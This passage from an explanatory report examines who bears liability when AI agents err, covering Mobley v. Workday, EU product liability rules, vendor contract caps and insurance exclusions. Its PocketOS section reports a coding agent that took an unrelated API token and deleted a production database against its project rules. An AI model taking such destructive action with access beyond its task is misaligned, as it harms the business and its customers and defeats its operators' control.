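The same policy can count against the agency. An owner who wrote "Confirm the customer's identity before changing a booking" would struggle to claim that impostors were unforeseeable, and foreseeability is one of the arguments AB 316 still allows. Evidence that the owner knew the instruction might fail would weaken the defence further. Salesforce's product managers, for instance, advise customers not to rely on instructions to force fixed behaviour. If the agency's transcripts showed skipped identity checks in March, a fraud in June would be very hard to excuse.

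Writing nothing down would not make the owner safer, because negligence depends on what a reasonable business would have foreseen, whether or not the owner thought about impostors. Without written instructions, the agent would also let more impostors through.

The hardship rule is different because no exact software check could replace it. A written instruction, some testing and a way to reach a manager may be all the care anyone could reasonably expect. The agency usually has no legal duty to be generous, though it can create one by promising customers fair treatment.

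### Mobley v. Workday

A claim against the agency is of little use if the agency can't pay or didn't know that its vendor's software was at fault. The injured person usually has no contract with the vendor, so suing the vendor requires a legal theory other than breach of contract. The most advanced attempt to establish one concerns hiring.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers. Every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023, Mobley sued Workday for discrimination but did not sue any of the employers.

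Workday replied that it was only a software vendor. But US laws against employment discrimination define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In law, an agent is a person or company acting on another's behalf, so the alleged agent here is Workday, not its software.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let a claim against Workday proceed, holding that a company can be liable as an agent if an employer delegates a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. According to the complaint, Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than "simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth".

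Lin contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker hasn't taken part in that decision, and neither has an email provider when an employer uses its service to send rejections.

Lin also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using the tool don't know this, so they lack the intent needed to be liable for deliberate discrimination. If the law didn't cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for that discrimination.

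The court assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and dismissed some claims because he hadn't alleged enough to suggest that Workday meant to discriminate. The remaining claims are for disparate impact, which means that a practice hurts one group more than others, whatever its purpose.

In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed other applicants over forty to join the age claim against Workday. According to Chang, Workday's software processed about 1.1 billion applications during the period the claim covers. On 22 June 2026, Lin also let claims under California law continue. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports the reasoning that Workday would be directly liable under that law for its own conduct on employers' behalf, even if no employer was liable.

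Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age-discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact, a position that two federal appeals courts have adopted, HR Dive reported. Lin disagreed and in July refused to allow an immediate appeal. Mealey's reported in *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) that the two sides were still gathering evidence. Neither Lin nor a jury had found that the software discriminated against anyone.

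### How far vendor liability could extend

Mobley's theory is hard to reconcile with agency law, because an agent normally acts under the control of the person who appointed it. Employers can't inspect or direct Workday's decision rules, so Workday could argue that it is an independent contractor, not an agent.

Chang, who favours vendor liability, replies that the law requires only a right of control, even if the principal seldom uses it. An employer can override a rejection, switch off a feature, audit the results or end the contract. This is a reasonable answer for a large employer, but the test is too broad by itself. Any customer can cancel a software subscription, and that doesn't make every software company its customers' agent.

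Chang's other, more useful test depends on how much of the decision the employer has handed over. An employer hands over none of it by using a vendor's database, but a great deal by using software that rejects people before anyone reads their applications. If recruiters formally review recommendations but almost never change them, Chang would treat the vendor as an agent. Someone who only publishes an open model wouldn't be an agent, because the employer has delegated nothing to them.

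California has moved in the same direction. Its October 2025 regulations define an employer's agent to include anyone who performs a traditional employer function on the employer's behalf, whether or not they use an automated decision system.

The test gives no clear answer for the travel agency's screening agent. The instruction "Reject anyone who has never led a tour" resembles the spreadsheet, because the owner chose the criterion. "Rank the applicants" leaves far more to the software. But the vendor sells a general agent builder and may not know that the agency uses it for hiring, whereas Workday sells screening as a service. A court might well decide that the owner delegated the ranking to a tool and not to the vendor.

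The agency has twelve employees, which is another obstacle because the federal laws in *Mobley* cover only employers with at least 15, or 20 for age discrimination. A rejected applicant would probably have to rely on state law, which often covers smaller firms. California's law covers employers with five or more employees.

Even a complete victory for Mobley would do little for the traveller whose hotel booking was cancelled by a stranger. Mobley's theory depends on the words "any agent" in discrimination laws, and no similar wording makes a vendor liable for a bad refund.

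### What the EU's product liability rules cover

European law gives claimants another way to hold suppliers liable, as manufacturers of a defective product, without having to prove carelessness. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly covers software, including software that a customer uses over the internet. It treats a provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover only products that first go on sale or into use after 9 December 2026.

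A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can legitimately expect or that the law requires. A product that lacks this safety is still defective even if it comes with a warning. A manufacturer remains responsible if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, so a vendor can't avoid liability by arguing that nobody programmed the harmful act.

The injured person can sue the vendor and, if the model was a defective component, its developer as well. Each may have to pay the full amount. The injured person could also sue the travel agency as a manufacturer if it presents the agent as its own product, though a logo above a chat window would probably not be enough.

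The directive's main limitation is the kind of harm it covers. It compensates only natural persons, not companies, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. A purely financial loss, a breach of privacy or discrimination isn't grounds for a claim by itself.

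| What the agent does | Covered by the directive? | Another possible route |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refuses a $600 refund | No, the loss is purely financial | Contract or consumer law |
| Shows a stranger a traveller's itinerary | No, it is a breach of privacy | Data protection law |
| Rejects an applicant because of age | No, it is discrimination | Employment law |
| Leaves a nut allergy out of a meal request, and the traveller becomes seriously ill | Yes, if a defect caused it | Contract or negligence |
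| Permanently deletes a customer's holiday photos | Yes, if a defect caused it and recovering them costs money | Contract or negligence |
| Deletes the agency's booking records | No, the agency is a company and the data is for work | Its contract with the vendor |

A wrongly refused refund is therefore outside the directive, however defective the software was, as is almost everything else likely to go wrong in the agency's daily business. The customer keeps any claim under national contract or consumer law, but that claim will normally be against the agency.

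### Proving that software was defective

When the directive does apply, it helps an injured person considerably with evidence. The claimant normally has to prove the damage, the defect and that the defect caused the damage, but a traveller can't inspect the internals of a language model to do that. Once the traveller presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose the relevant evidence it holds.

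The court must presume a defect in any of three situations:

- The vendor fails to disclose relevant evidence as required.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

A missing log can trigger the second presumption if the law required the product to keep one. Once a defect is established, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.

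Some claims may be too complex to prove even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works. In the allergy case, the traveller might produce a conversation that mentions the allergy and a meal request that omits it. The vendor could try to rebut the presumption by showing that the agency had never connected the field for dietary needs.

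A manufacturer can usually escape liability for a defect that arose after it released the product, but not if the defect came from software or updates within its control. If the vendor switches to a new model in June and the agent starts omitting allergies, the vendor can't rely on the product's good record in May. It can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence.

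Under the directive, a contract can't limit what the manufacturer owes the injured person, so a liability cap in the vendor's terms may reduce what the travel agency can recover but doesn't affect the traveller's claim. If a defect and someone else's mistake together caused the illness, the vendor is still fully liable to the traveller, though national law may let it recover part of the compensation from the other party.

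### When the new rules take effect

The directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries were running late. By September 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had completed theirs, and twelve others had drafts (Baird, 2026). Germany's parliament held its first reading in March, and the law is due to take effect on 9 December (A&O Shearman, *Germany*, 2026). Claimants generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured traveller may therefore have to rely temporarily on the older national law.

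The old rules also continue to cover products already on the market by 9 December 2026, so an agent builder that the vendor launched in 2025 could stay under them for years. A substantial modification, which can be a software update, brings the product under the new rules. As under the AI Act, it may be unclear whether replacing the language model counts as one.

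## How contracts divide risk between vendor and customer

When the travel agency's AI agent overpays customers, the agency loses the money. European product liability law doesn't cover a company's financial losses, so the agency's main claim is against the vendor, under the contract the owner accepted when signing up. That contract also affects whether the agency can recover anything from the vendor after compensating an injured customer.

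Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) warns that businesses often use agents under terms written for passive, predictable software firmly under human control. A booking database changes a record only when somebody tells it to, so a vendor could reasonably make the customer responsible for the results. That is harder to justify for a product that chooses its own actions.

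### The clauses that decide who pays

| Clause | What it settles | What it means if the agent overpays customers |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty and disclaimer | What the vendor promises about the product, and what it refuses to promise | Without a broken promise, the agency may have no claim |
| Excluded losses | Which kinds of loss the vendor won't pay for at all | The vendor may argue that overpaid refunds are among them |
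| Liability cap | The most that the vendor has to pay | The agency bears everything above the cap |
| Indemnity | Who covers certain losses or legal claims | Usually nothing, because no outsider is making a claim |
| Duty to supervise | What the customer has to check | The vendor may argue that the agency should have noticed sooner |
| Audit rights | Whether the customer can inspect logs, controls and test results | The agency may be able to prove that a check failed |
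| Notice of changes | Whether the vendor must warn customers before it changes the product | The agency may have time to test the new version |

To recover money, the agency must first show that the vendor broke a promise. It can then recover only losses that the contract doesn't exclude, up to the cap. A high cap therefore doesn't help the agency if the vendor promised nothing about the agent's conduct.

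Vendors usually exclude consequential losses, which depend on the customer's particular circumstances, and accept some liability for direct losses, which follow naturally from the breach. The distinction goes back to *Hadley v Baxendale*, an 1854 English case in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late. The mill couldn't recover its lost profits because the carrier had no reason to know the mill would stand idle. An overpaid refund looks like a direct loss, since paying refunds was the agent's job. If the overpayments emptied the agency's account and it lost a lease as a result, that loss would probably be consequential. The agency can avoid much of the argument if the contract lists overpaid refunds as a direct loss.

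Vendors' indemnities mostly cover claims by third parties, such as a photographer's complaint that the model copied a picture. Customers often indemnify vendors as well. If a traveller sues the vendor over something a travel agency's AI agent did, the agency may have to cover the vendor's costs.

Courts don't enforce every liability cap. Under Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that relies on a cap in its own standard terms generally has to show that the cap was reasonable. US courts usually uphold caps between businesses, with exceptions such as fraud and, in many states, gross negligence.

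### What suppliers promise about instructions

The largest suppliers' standard terms give customers little to enforce. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic all refuse responsibility for how customers use or act on their AI's output, according to Reworked, a trade publication. Major providers also exclude consequential losses and typically cap damages at the previous twelve months' fees.

| Supplier | Standard position on output | What it means for the $200 rule |
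|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supplies its services "as is" | The agency accepts the product with its faults, including missed instructions |
| Microsoft | Customers are responsible for how they use Copilot's output, with no guarantee that it is accurate or suitable for decisions | The agency answers for a refund that it let Copilot decide |
| Google | No warranty that output is accurate | A wrong refund is not by itself a breach of contract |
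| Anthropic | No warranty that output is accurate | A wrong refund is not by itself a breach of contract |

A negotiated contract may add stronger promises. Without them, the owner has no contractual assurance that the agent will obey a written instruction, even one that says "never."

Other companies that an agent deals with can impose their own terms. PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk* quotes terms from the US bank Chase that hold whoever deploys an agent "responsible for any actions or errors" it causes, even when it exceeds the authority it was given. If the travel agency's agent used a Chase account under those terms, the owner's written limit would be no defence against the bank.

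TermScout, a company that rates contracts, has compared AI vendors' terms with those for software as a service (software that customers rent over the internet). Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports that 88 percent of AI vendors capped their own liability, compared with 81 percent of software-as-a-service vendors overall. Only 38 percent of AI vendors capped the customer's liability, compared with 44 percent overall.

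Those differences are modest, but AI vendors are much less likely to promise that the product works as described. State of AI, summarising the same TermScout research from March 2025, reports that 17 percent of AI vendors warranted compliance with their own documentation, compared with 42 percent of software-as-a-service vendors. This warranty could matter more to the agency than a somewhat higher cap. With it, the agency can point to a specific promise the vendor broke if the manual says that the software enforces a refund limit and the software lets a $900 payment through.

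### A $400,000 loss under a $24,000 cap

Suppose the agency pays its vendor $24,000 a year. On 1 June, the vendor switches to a new model without telling the agency. The new model gives more weight to the owner's hardship rule than the old one, and the agent starts refunding non-refundable trips to almost anyone who mentions a difficulty. Over the next 100 days, it makes 1,000 wrong refunds averaging $400 each. The agency has lost $400,000 by the time its accountant notices in September.

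The law might require some customers to return money paid by mistake, but pursuing a thousand people for about $400 each would be slow and unpopular. This example assumes the agency recovers none of it.

The contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. Even if the agency proves a breach, the vendor pays $24,000 and the agency bears the other $376,000, or 94 percent. If the vendor supplied the product "as is", there may be no breach to prove, and the agency would bear the whole loss. Different terms would give these results:

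| Terms | Vendor pays | Agency bears |
|---|---|---|
| Product supplied "as is", with any cap | $0 | $400,000 (100%) |
| Promise that software will enforce the $200 limit; cap of one year's fees | $24,000 | $376,000 (94%) |
| Promise that software will enforce the $200 limit; cap of three years' fees | $72,000 | $328,000 (82%) |
| Promise that software will enforce the $200 limit; separate $500,000 cap for breaking that promise | $400,000 | $0 |

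To recover the full loss, the agency needs both a promise specific enough for the vendor to break and a much higher cap on the vendor's liability for breaking it. Tripling the cap would still leave the agency with 82 percent of the loss.

Notice of the new model could have prevented the loss without changing who pays. With 30 days' warning and access to the new version, the owner could have tested it on a few hardship cases and found that the agent had become too generous. Notice would not have helped an owner who didn't test the new version.

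Checking the payment account would also have taken little effort. The agency was losing about $4,000 a day, so if the owner had compared refunds with approvals every week, the overpayments would have reached about $28,000 before anyone stopped them. If the vendor had breached the contract and the ordinary one-year cap had applied, the agency would have borne only $4,000 of that loss.

The vendor would cite the missing checks in its defence. Under contract law, a claimant generally can't recover losses it could reasonably have avoided, and a clause requiring the agency to supervise the agent would strengthen that defence. Even with the $500,000 cap, the vendor could argue that it owed little for the refunds made after the first week or two.

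### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs bookings, payments and customer records for car rental businesses. On Friday, 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database that its customers were using. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is the founder's account, written while the data was still missing.

The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. When login details didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

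To do that, the agent needed an API token, a kind of password that lets one program send commands to another. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletion. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's software completed the deletion in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

The written instructions in Cursor's system prompt and PocketOS's project rules should have discouraged this. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken. Its answer is poor evidence of why it acted, but Crane confirms that the rules it listed were consistent with Cursor's documented prompt and the project's rules.

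One of the rules, as the agent reproduced it, began "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands". Git manages versions of code, and the command that deleted the live database wasn't a git command. Most engineers would see that the deletion was at least as unacceptable, but in a contract dispute a supplier could argue that the agent hadn't broken the rule as written.

#### Conflicting accounts of recovery

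The deletion appeared to erase the backups too. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data, and Crane had contacted lawyers.

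Railway's account is more reassuring. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The old route the agent used had only made the backups look unavailable on screen. Railway recovered the database, and Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) that the data was restored "apparently in full".

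Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying the recovery took 30 minutes. Cooper counted from when Railway connected with Crane, while the 30 hours in Crane's first post ran from the deletion. By Crane's account, Cooper had replied to a public message soon after the deletion, so it isn't clear why the recovery took until Sunday. Crane's post drew millions of views, and a customer with less public attention might have waited longer.

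Crane also said that every Railway token had full power over an account. Abdelwahab replied that Railway did offer narrower tokens, but conceded that its process for creating tokens hadn't made the right choice obvious.

#### What each company could have prevented

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists Anthropic, Cursor and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, as the alleged developers, and PocketOS and Crane as the deployers. Including Railway, four companies could have acted differently.

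| Company | Part in the incident | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trained the model | Made the model more likely to stop and ask before deleting anything |
| Anysphere | Made Cursor, the agent product | Held the command until a person approved it |
| Railway | Hosted the data and carried out the deletion | Delayed the deletion, asked for confirmation, or steered Crane to a narrower token |
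| PocketOS | Used the agent and stored the token | Kept the token out of the agent's reach and a recent backup with another company |

Railway had the simplest remedy. Its dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but deletions requested by other software had no such delay. Railway added one within days. Anysphere is in an awkward position because Crane quotes its documentation as describing guardrails that can stop commands that might destroy production environments. Whether that description is an enforceable promise depends on the contract, and a disclaimer may override it.

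If PocketOS had permanently lost the data, it would probably have borne most of the cost under standard terms. Anthropic's terms follow the pattern that Reworked describes, though PocketOS may have had no direct contract with Anthropic if it used the model through Cursor. If Anysphere's and Railway's terms were similar, PocketOS could have recovered at most about a year's fees from each, even after proving a breach. The suppliers could also have argued that lost customers and days of emergency work were consequential losses. The car rental firms would have had to claim from PocketOS, probably under a contract that also capped liability.

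PocketOS had people who could read the command, trace the token and rebuild bookings from other systems. The owner of the travel agency may not know that a token exists, let alone what it allows. A less technical business has fewer ways to prevent such a loss and would find it harder to prove which supplier was at fault.

### Do vendors' reasons justify the cap?

Vendors can argue that they should not bear the risk of instructions they neither write nor control. *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, from the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the usual arrangement. The customer pays for access and is responsible for how it uses the tool, while the vendor maintains the model and has its liability capped. The article calls this reasonable for passive AI, where a person makes every important decision, but less reasonable for agents.

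Prices help explain why vendors cap their liability. The agency pays $24,000 a year, or 48 cents a conversation. To cover a possible $900 mistake in each conversation, a vendor would have to charge more, and careful customers would end up paying for the mistakes of careless ones. Many customers can also lose money at the same time. If the June update caused the same $400,000 loss at 1,000 customers, the vendor would face claims of $400 million on annual fees of $24 million.

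Whether a lack of control justifies the cap depends on what caused the loss:

| Cause of the overpayments | Who controlled it | Does lack of control justify the vendor's cap? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner writes "Be generous with refunds" | Agency | Yes |
| The owner leaves the refund-limit field blank | Agency | Yes |
| The owner enters $200, but the software doesn't enforce it | Vendor | No |
| The vendor changes the model without notice | Vendor | No |
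| A customer's false claim misleads the agent | Both, since the agency connected the refund tool and the vendor designed how it works | Only in part |

Vendors also see more than the argument implies, because the agency's instructions pass through the vendor's software in every conversation. The vendor may not know what the owner means by hardship, but it can enforce a number in a settings field without knowing that. Railway likewise had no way of knowing what Crane wanted from the coding agent, but it could still delay every deletion by 48 hours.

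The risk of many claims at once is a better argument for a cap, because it applies even when the vendor is entirely at fault. But it supports some limit on liability, not necessarily a cap of one year's fees for every kind of failure. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) lists exceptions to the cap as a usual element of these clauses. A vendor could keep the low cap for losses caused by a customer's instructions and accept a higher one for failures of its own software.

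### Colorado's limits on shifting blame

A contract can also shift liability for discrimination. Suppose the agency buys a product sold for screening job applicants, and the contract requires the agency to cover all claims against the vendor. A 58-year-old applicant wins $100,000 for age discrimination. The court attributes 70 percent of the fault to the vendor, whose software marked down applicants with long careers, and 30 percent to the agency, whose manager approved the rankings without reading them. Under the contract, the agency could have to pay the vendor's $70,000 as well as its own $30,000.

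Colorado will restrict such clauses from 1 January 2027 under the law that Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, advise companies to check their vendor contracts against immediately. The Colorado General Assembly put the rules in section 6-1-1707 of the state's statutes. They apply to claims under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws over a consequential decision that the technology materially influenced:

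- **Fault:** the court divides it between developers and deployers according to each one's share.
- **Unintended uses:** a developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for.
- **Indemnities:** a contract term is void if it makes one party cover the other's liability for the other's own discriminatory acts or omissions.

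In the example, the agency's promise to cover the vendor's $70,000 would be void. The section doesn't itself make either company liable for the other's share, though existing law may sometimes let the applicant collect the full award from one of them.

If the vendor had instead sold the product only for customer service, and the owner had typed in "Rank the applicants", the vendor would have no liability under this section. It could still enforce the agency's indemnity if it had met its own duties to provide information. It could probably meet those duties by doing nothing, because they cover only uses that the vendor offered.

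The section's effect on a liability cap is less certain. Suppose the agency has paid the full $100,000 and wants $70,000 back, but the contract caps the vendor's liability at $24,000. The section voids terms that have the effect of holding a party harmless for its own discrimination, which might include this cap. But it leaves other commercial terms enforceable, so the vendor could argue that the cap still applies.

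Few of the agency's losses fall under these rules. They don't apply to the $400,000 in refunds, because refunding travellers is neither discrimination nor a consequential decision. Nor would they apply to the PocketOS deletion or to a purely federal claim like Derek Mobley's age claim against Workday. (Colorado's separate duties on notices and records don't divide losses between the companies, and the section leaves both free to buy insurance.)

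### Who can negotiate better terms

The Morgan Lewis article reports that large, sophisticated customers have begun to ask for performance warranties, audit rights and liability tied to results. Vendors are resisting some of these demands, but terms are slowly shifting in customers' favor in at least some deals.

Vendors seem more willing to provide information than to accept liability for wrong answers. ThoughtRiver's guide *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (July 2026) lists AI audit rights and notice of incidents among the clauses becoming standard. Accuracy warranties and liability for hallucinations (false output presented as fact) are still disputed. An audit right would help the agency prove what happened in June, but it wouldn't raise the $24,000 cap.

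A small firm usually has to accept the vendor's standard form. Legal Evolution compared 880 vendor forms and 117 customer forms with 289 negotiated agreements, which it treated as the best measure of normal market terms. Both kinds of form differed from the negotiated agreements. A firm that clicks "accept" therefore gets the vendor's opening position, while a larger firm may negotiate better terms for the same product.

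Small buyers also have trouble learning which AI terms are normal. TermScout's *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* explains that the company doesn't score AI-specific clauses because the market hasn't settled on benchmarks. TermScout can tell a buyer whether an ordinary liability cap favours the vendor, but not whether a model transparency clause does.

In April 2026, The Register, a technology news site, asked large software companies who is responsible when an agent's bad decision costs a business money. Microsoft and SAP declined to comment, and Workday, Salesforce, ServiceNow and Oracle didn't respond, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). This is weak evidence about their contracts, since companies often avoid legal questions from reporters, but buyers who want to know a vendor's position before choosing a product can't learn it from this reporting.

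### Terms that would make enforcement verifiable

"The agent will follow the customer's instructions" is a poor contract term even if a vendor agrees to it. It covers the hardship rule as well as the refund limit, and nobody could prove compliance with both in the same way. The agency would do better to list the rules that software must enforce and to ask for evidence on each one. For the refund limit, the contract could include the following:

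| Term | How the agency could check it |
|---|---|
| Software blocks any refund that takes a booking's total above $200, unless a manager's login has recorded an approval for at least the new total | Try single and split refunds on a test booking |
| If the software can't complete this check, it blocks the refund | Ask the vendor to switch off the approval record during a test |
| The vendor logs every refund request, check, result and version number, and lets the agency download the log every day | Match the log to the payment company's records |
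| The vendor gives 30 days' notice of changes to the model, its own instructions or the tools, with access to the new version and the option to keep the old one for 60 days | Compare version numbers in the log with the notices |
| The vendor reports any failure of the check within three days of discovering it, even if another customer found it | Ask for the incident history at each renewal |
| If the log for a refund is missing, the agency doesn't have to prove that the check failed | Keep daily copies and report gaps promptly |
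| Refunds that break the limit count as direct losses, with a separate cap of $500,000 | Read the cap and exclusions together before signing |

The missing-log term puts the risk of poor records on the company that keeps them, much as the EU's product liability directive does for a manufacturer that fails to disclose evidence. The vendor would reasonably want exceptions, such as for refunds that the agency's staff made directly through the payment account. It might also want to exclude losses that continue after it has reported a problem, which would give the agency a reason to read the vendor's notices.

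A vendor should not promise fair results under the hardship rule, but it could promise that software will send cases the agent marks as hardship to a manager, and that the agency can download every refusal for review. The agent might fail to mark a case, so the agency would also have to read a sample of the refusals in unmarked cases.

If a vendor won't pay for wrong output, the customer can use that refusal to negotiate for other duties. National Law Review suggests duties to detect inaccurate output or to involve a person in decisions. The vendor may agree more readily to a required approval than to an open-ended promise to pay. For the refund limit, the approval would also prevent more of the loss.

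A firm paying $24,000 a year may get none of these terms. It can still ask whether the refund limit is a software setting or a sentence in the prompt, keep a dated copy of the manual that describes the limit, and test the limit before connecting the payment account. A trade association might negotiate better terms, because if 500 agencies each spent $24,000 a year, the vendor would receive $12 million in annual revenue.

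Even a good clause depends on the vendor's ability to pay. If the June update caused large losses at many customers, a small vendor that had promised $500,000 to each of them could go bankrupt before the agency collected anything.

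## Insurance for losses caused by agents

If the vendor's contract leaves the travel agency with most of a loss, insurance might still pay for it. The agency probably already has several business policies, but insurers designed them mainly for accidents, lawsuits, hackers and thieves. A loss caused by an agent misapplying a written rule may not fit any of these.

### Four ordinary policies

Suppose the owner makes a claim for the $400,000 in wrong refunds that followed the vendor's change of model. Exact wording varies, but four common kinds of policy would usually respond as follows:

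| Policy | What it normally covers | Problem with the over-refunds | Agent's mistake it might cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | Claims for bodily injury, damage to physical property, and a few other harms such as defamation | Nobody suffered an injury, and no property broke | Leaving a nut allergy out of a meal request |
| Professional liability | Clients' claims over mistakes in a professional service | Paying refunds is administration, and no client is complaining | Giving a client wrong advice about a visa |
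| Cyber | Losses from security incidents and breaches of personal data | There was no intruder, and the agent used a tool the agency had given it | Showing a stranger a traveller's itinerary |
| Crime | Theft by employees and some frauds by outsiders | The agent isn't a dishonest employee, and most of the customers told no lies | Sending money to an impostor, if the wording extends to tricks played on software |

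The first two are liability policies, which pay when someone else makes a claim against the policyholder. The customers who received too much money have nothing to claim, so the agency needs first-party cover, which pays for the policyholder's own losses. Cyber and crime policies provide some of this cover, but only for the events they list.

Wrong output from an AI system doesn't usually trigger cyber cover, because it is an operational error (*Old Policies for New Technology*, by the law firm Ropes & Gray). PocketOS had the same difficulty when its coding agent deleted data with valid credentials, because there was no attacker and possibly no insured event (Salangsang, 2026, *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*).

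Ropes & Gray considers technology errors and omissions insurance more relevant. This is professional liability cover for technology companies. The vendor may have such a policy, and it might pay if the agency sued. But it would pay only what the vendor owed, which the contract may cap at $24,000.

Under a crime policy, the owner could argue that some customers had invented their hardship. But even an obvious fraud can lead to a dispute over which policy applies. In 2024, criminals used deepfake video calls to persuade an employee of Arup, a British engineering firm, to transfer about $25 million. A claim like this could involve several kinds of cover, and the parties would probably argue about whether the transfer was voluntary (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*).

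A policy that did cover the over-refunds might still pay nothing because of its deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder bears. With a $10,000 deductible, the insurer pays $390,000 if the 1,000 refunds count as one event, but nothing if each $400 refund counts as a separate event, because each is below the deductible. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by the agent insurer AIUC, advises insurers to consider specifying when separate losses count as one event.

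### The new exclusions

Most policies used to neither mention nor exclude AI, which coverage lawyers call "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this to the "silent cyber" problem of twenty years ago, when insurers realised that ordinary policies were covering hacking losses they had never priced. They then added exclusions and sold separate cyber policies. According to Lyons, insurers are now doing the same with AI, but faster.

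Verisk's ISO unit writes the standard forms on which most US general liability policies are based. In January 2026, it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes:

- **CG 40 47** excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 40 48** excludes only personal and advertising injury.
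- **CG 35 08** excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that covers products and completed work.

These forms make no difference to the over-refunds, which general liability insurance wouldn't have covered anyway. The first form matters much more in the allergy case, because it removes cover for one of the few agent mistakes that an ordinary general liability policy is suited to cover. According to Lyons, the form defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code. That definition would include practically any agent built on a language model.

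The form excludes injury "arising out of" generative AI, and people will disagree about what that phrase covers. Suppose the agent leaves a guest's allergy out of a request to a hotel, an employee at the agency checks the request without noticing, and the hotel's kitchen ignores the guest's own warning. The insurer could argue that the injury arose out of the agent's omission. The agency could reply that the employee and the kitchen could each have prevented it. US courts often read "arising out of" broadly, but they also tend to resolve real ambiguity in an exclusion against the insurer that wrote it.

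Some insurers have drafted broader exclusions. W. R. Berkley's form PC 51380, filed in late 2025, applies to professional liability policies and to policies that protect directors and officers. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with a list of 55 AI threats. They found that Berkley's form excludes 39 of the threats and Verisk's forms exclude only 3, though they warn that a broad reading of Verisk's wording would exclude many more. Berkley's form would be worse for the agency, because it could remove cover for bad advice to clients.

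### Filings and actual policies

AIG and Great American have also asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, which cites the Financial Times. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway had also filed Verisk's forms or their own equivalents by April 2026. A review of state filings found 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026.

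Despite the article's title, 2,369 is a count of filing records. A filing allows an insurer to use a form, and the insurer might then add it to 100,000 policies or to none. If every insurer had filed three forms in all 49 states, the 2,369 records would have come from only about 16 insurers.

Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the forms, told Jergler in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies evidence to underwriters, also says in Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that "just because it's filed doesn't mean that it's been implemented." The number of businesses that have lost cover is therefore unknown.

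Insurers have some reason to avoid broad AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Jergler that broad exclusions could make a policy less attractive, and that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers make money by arranging cover, so they have an interest in keeping it available.

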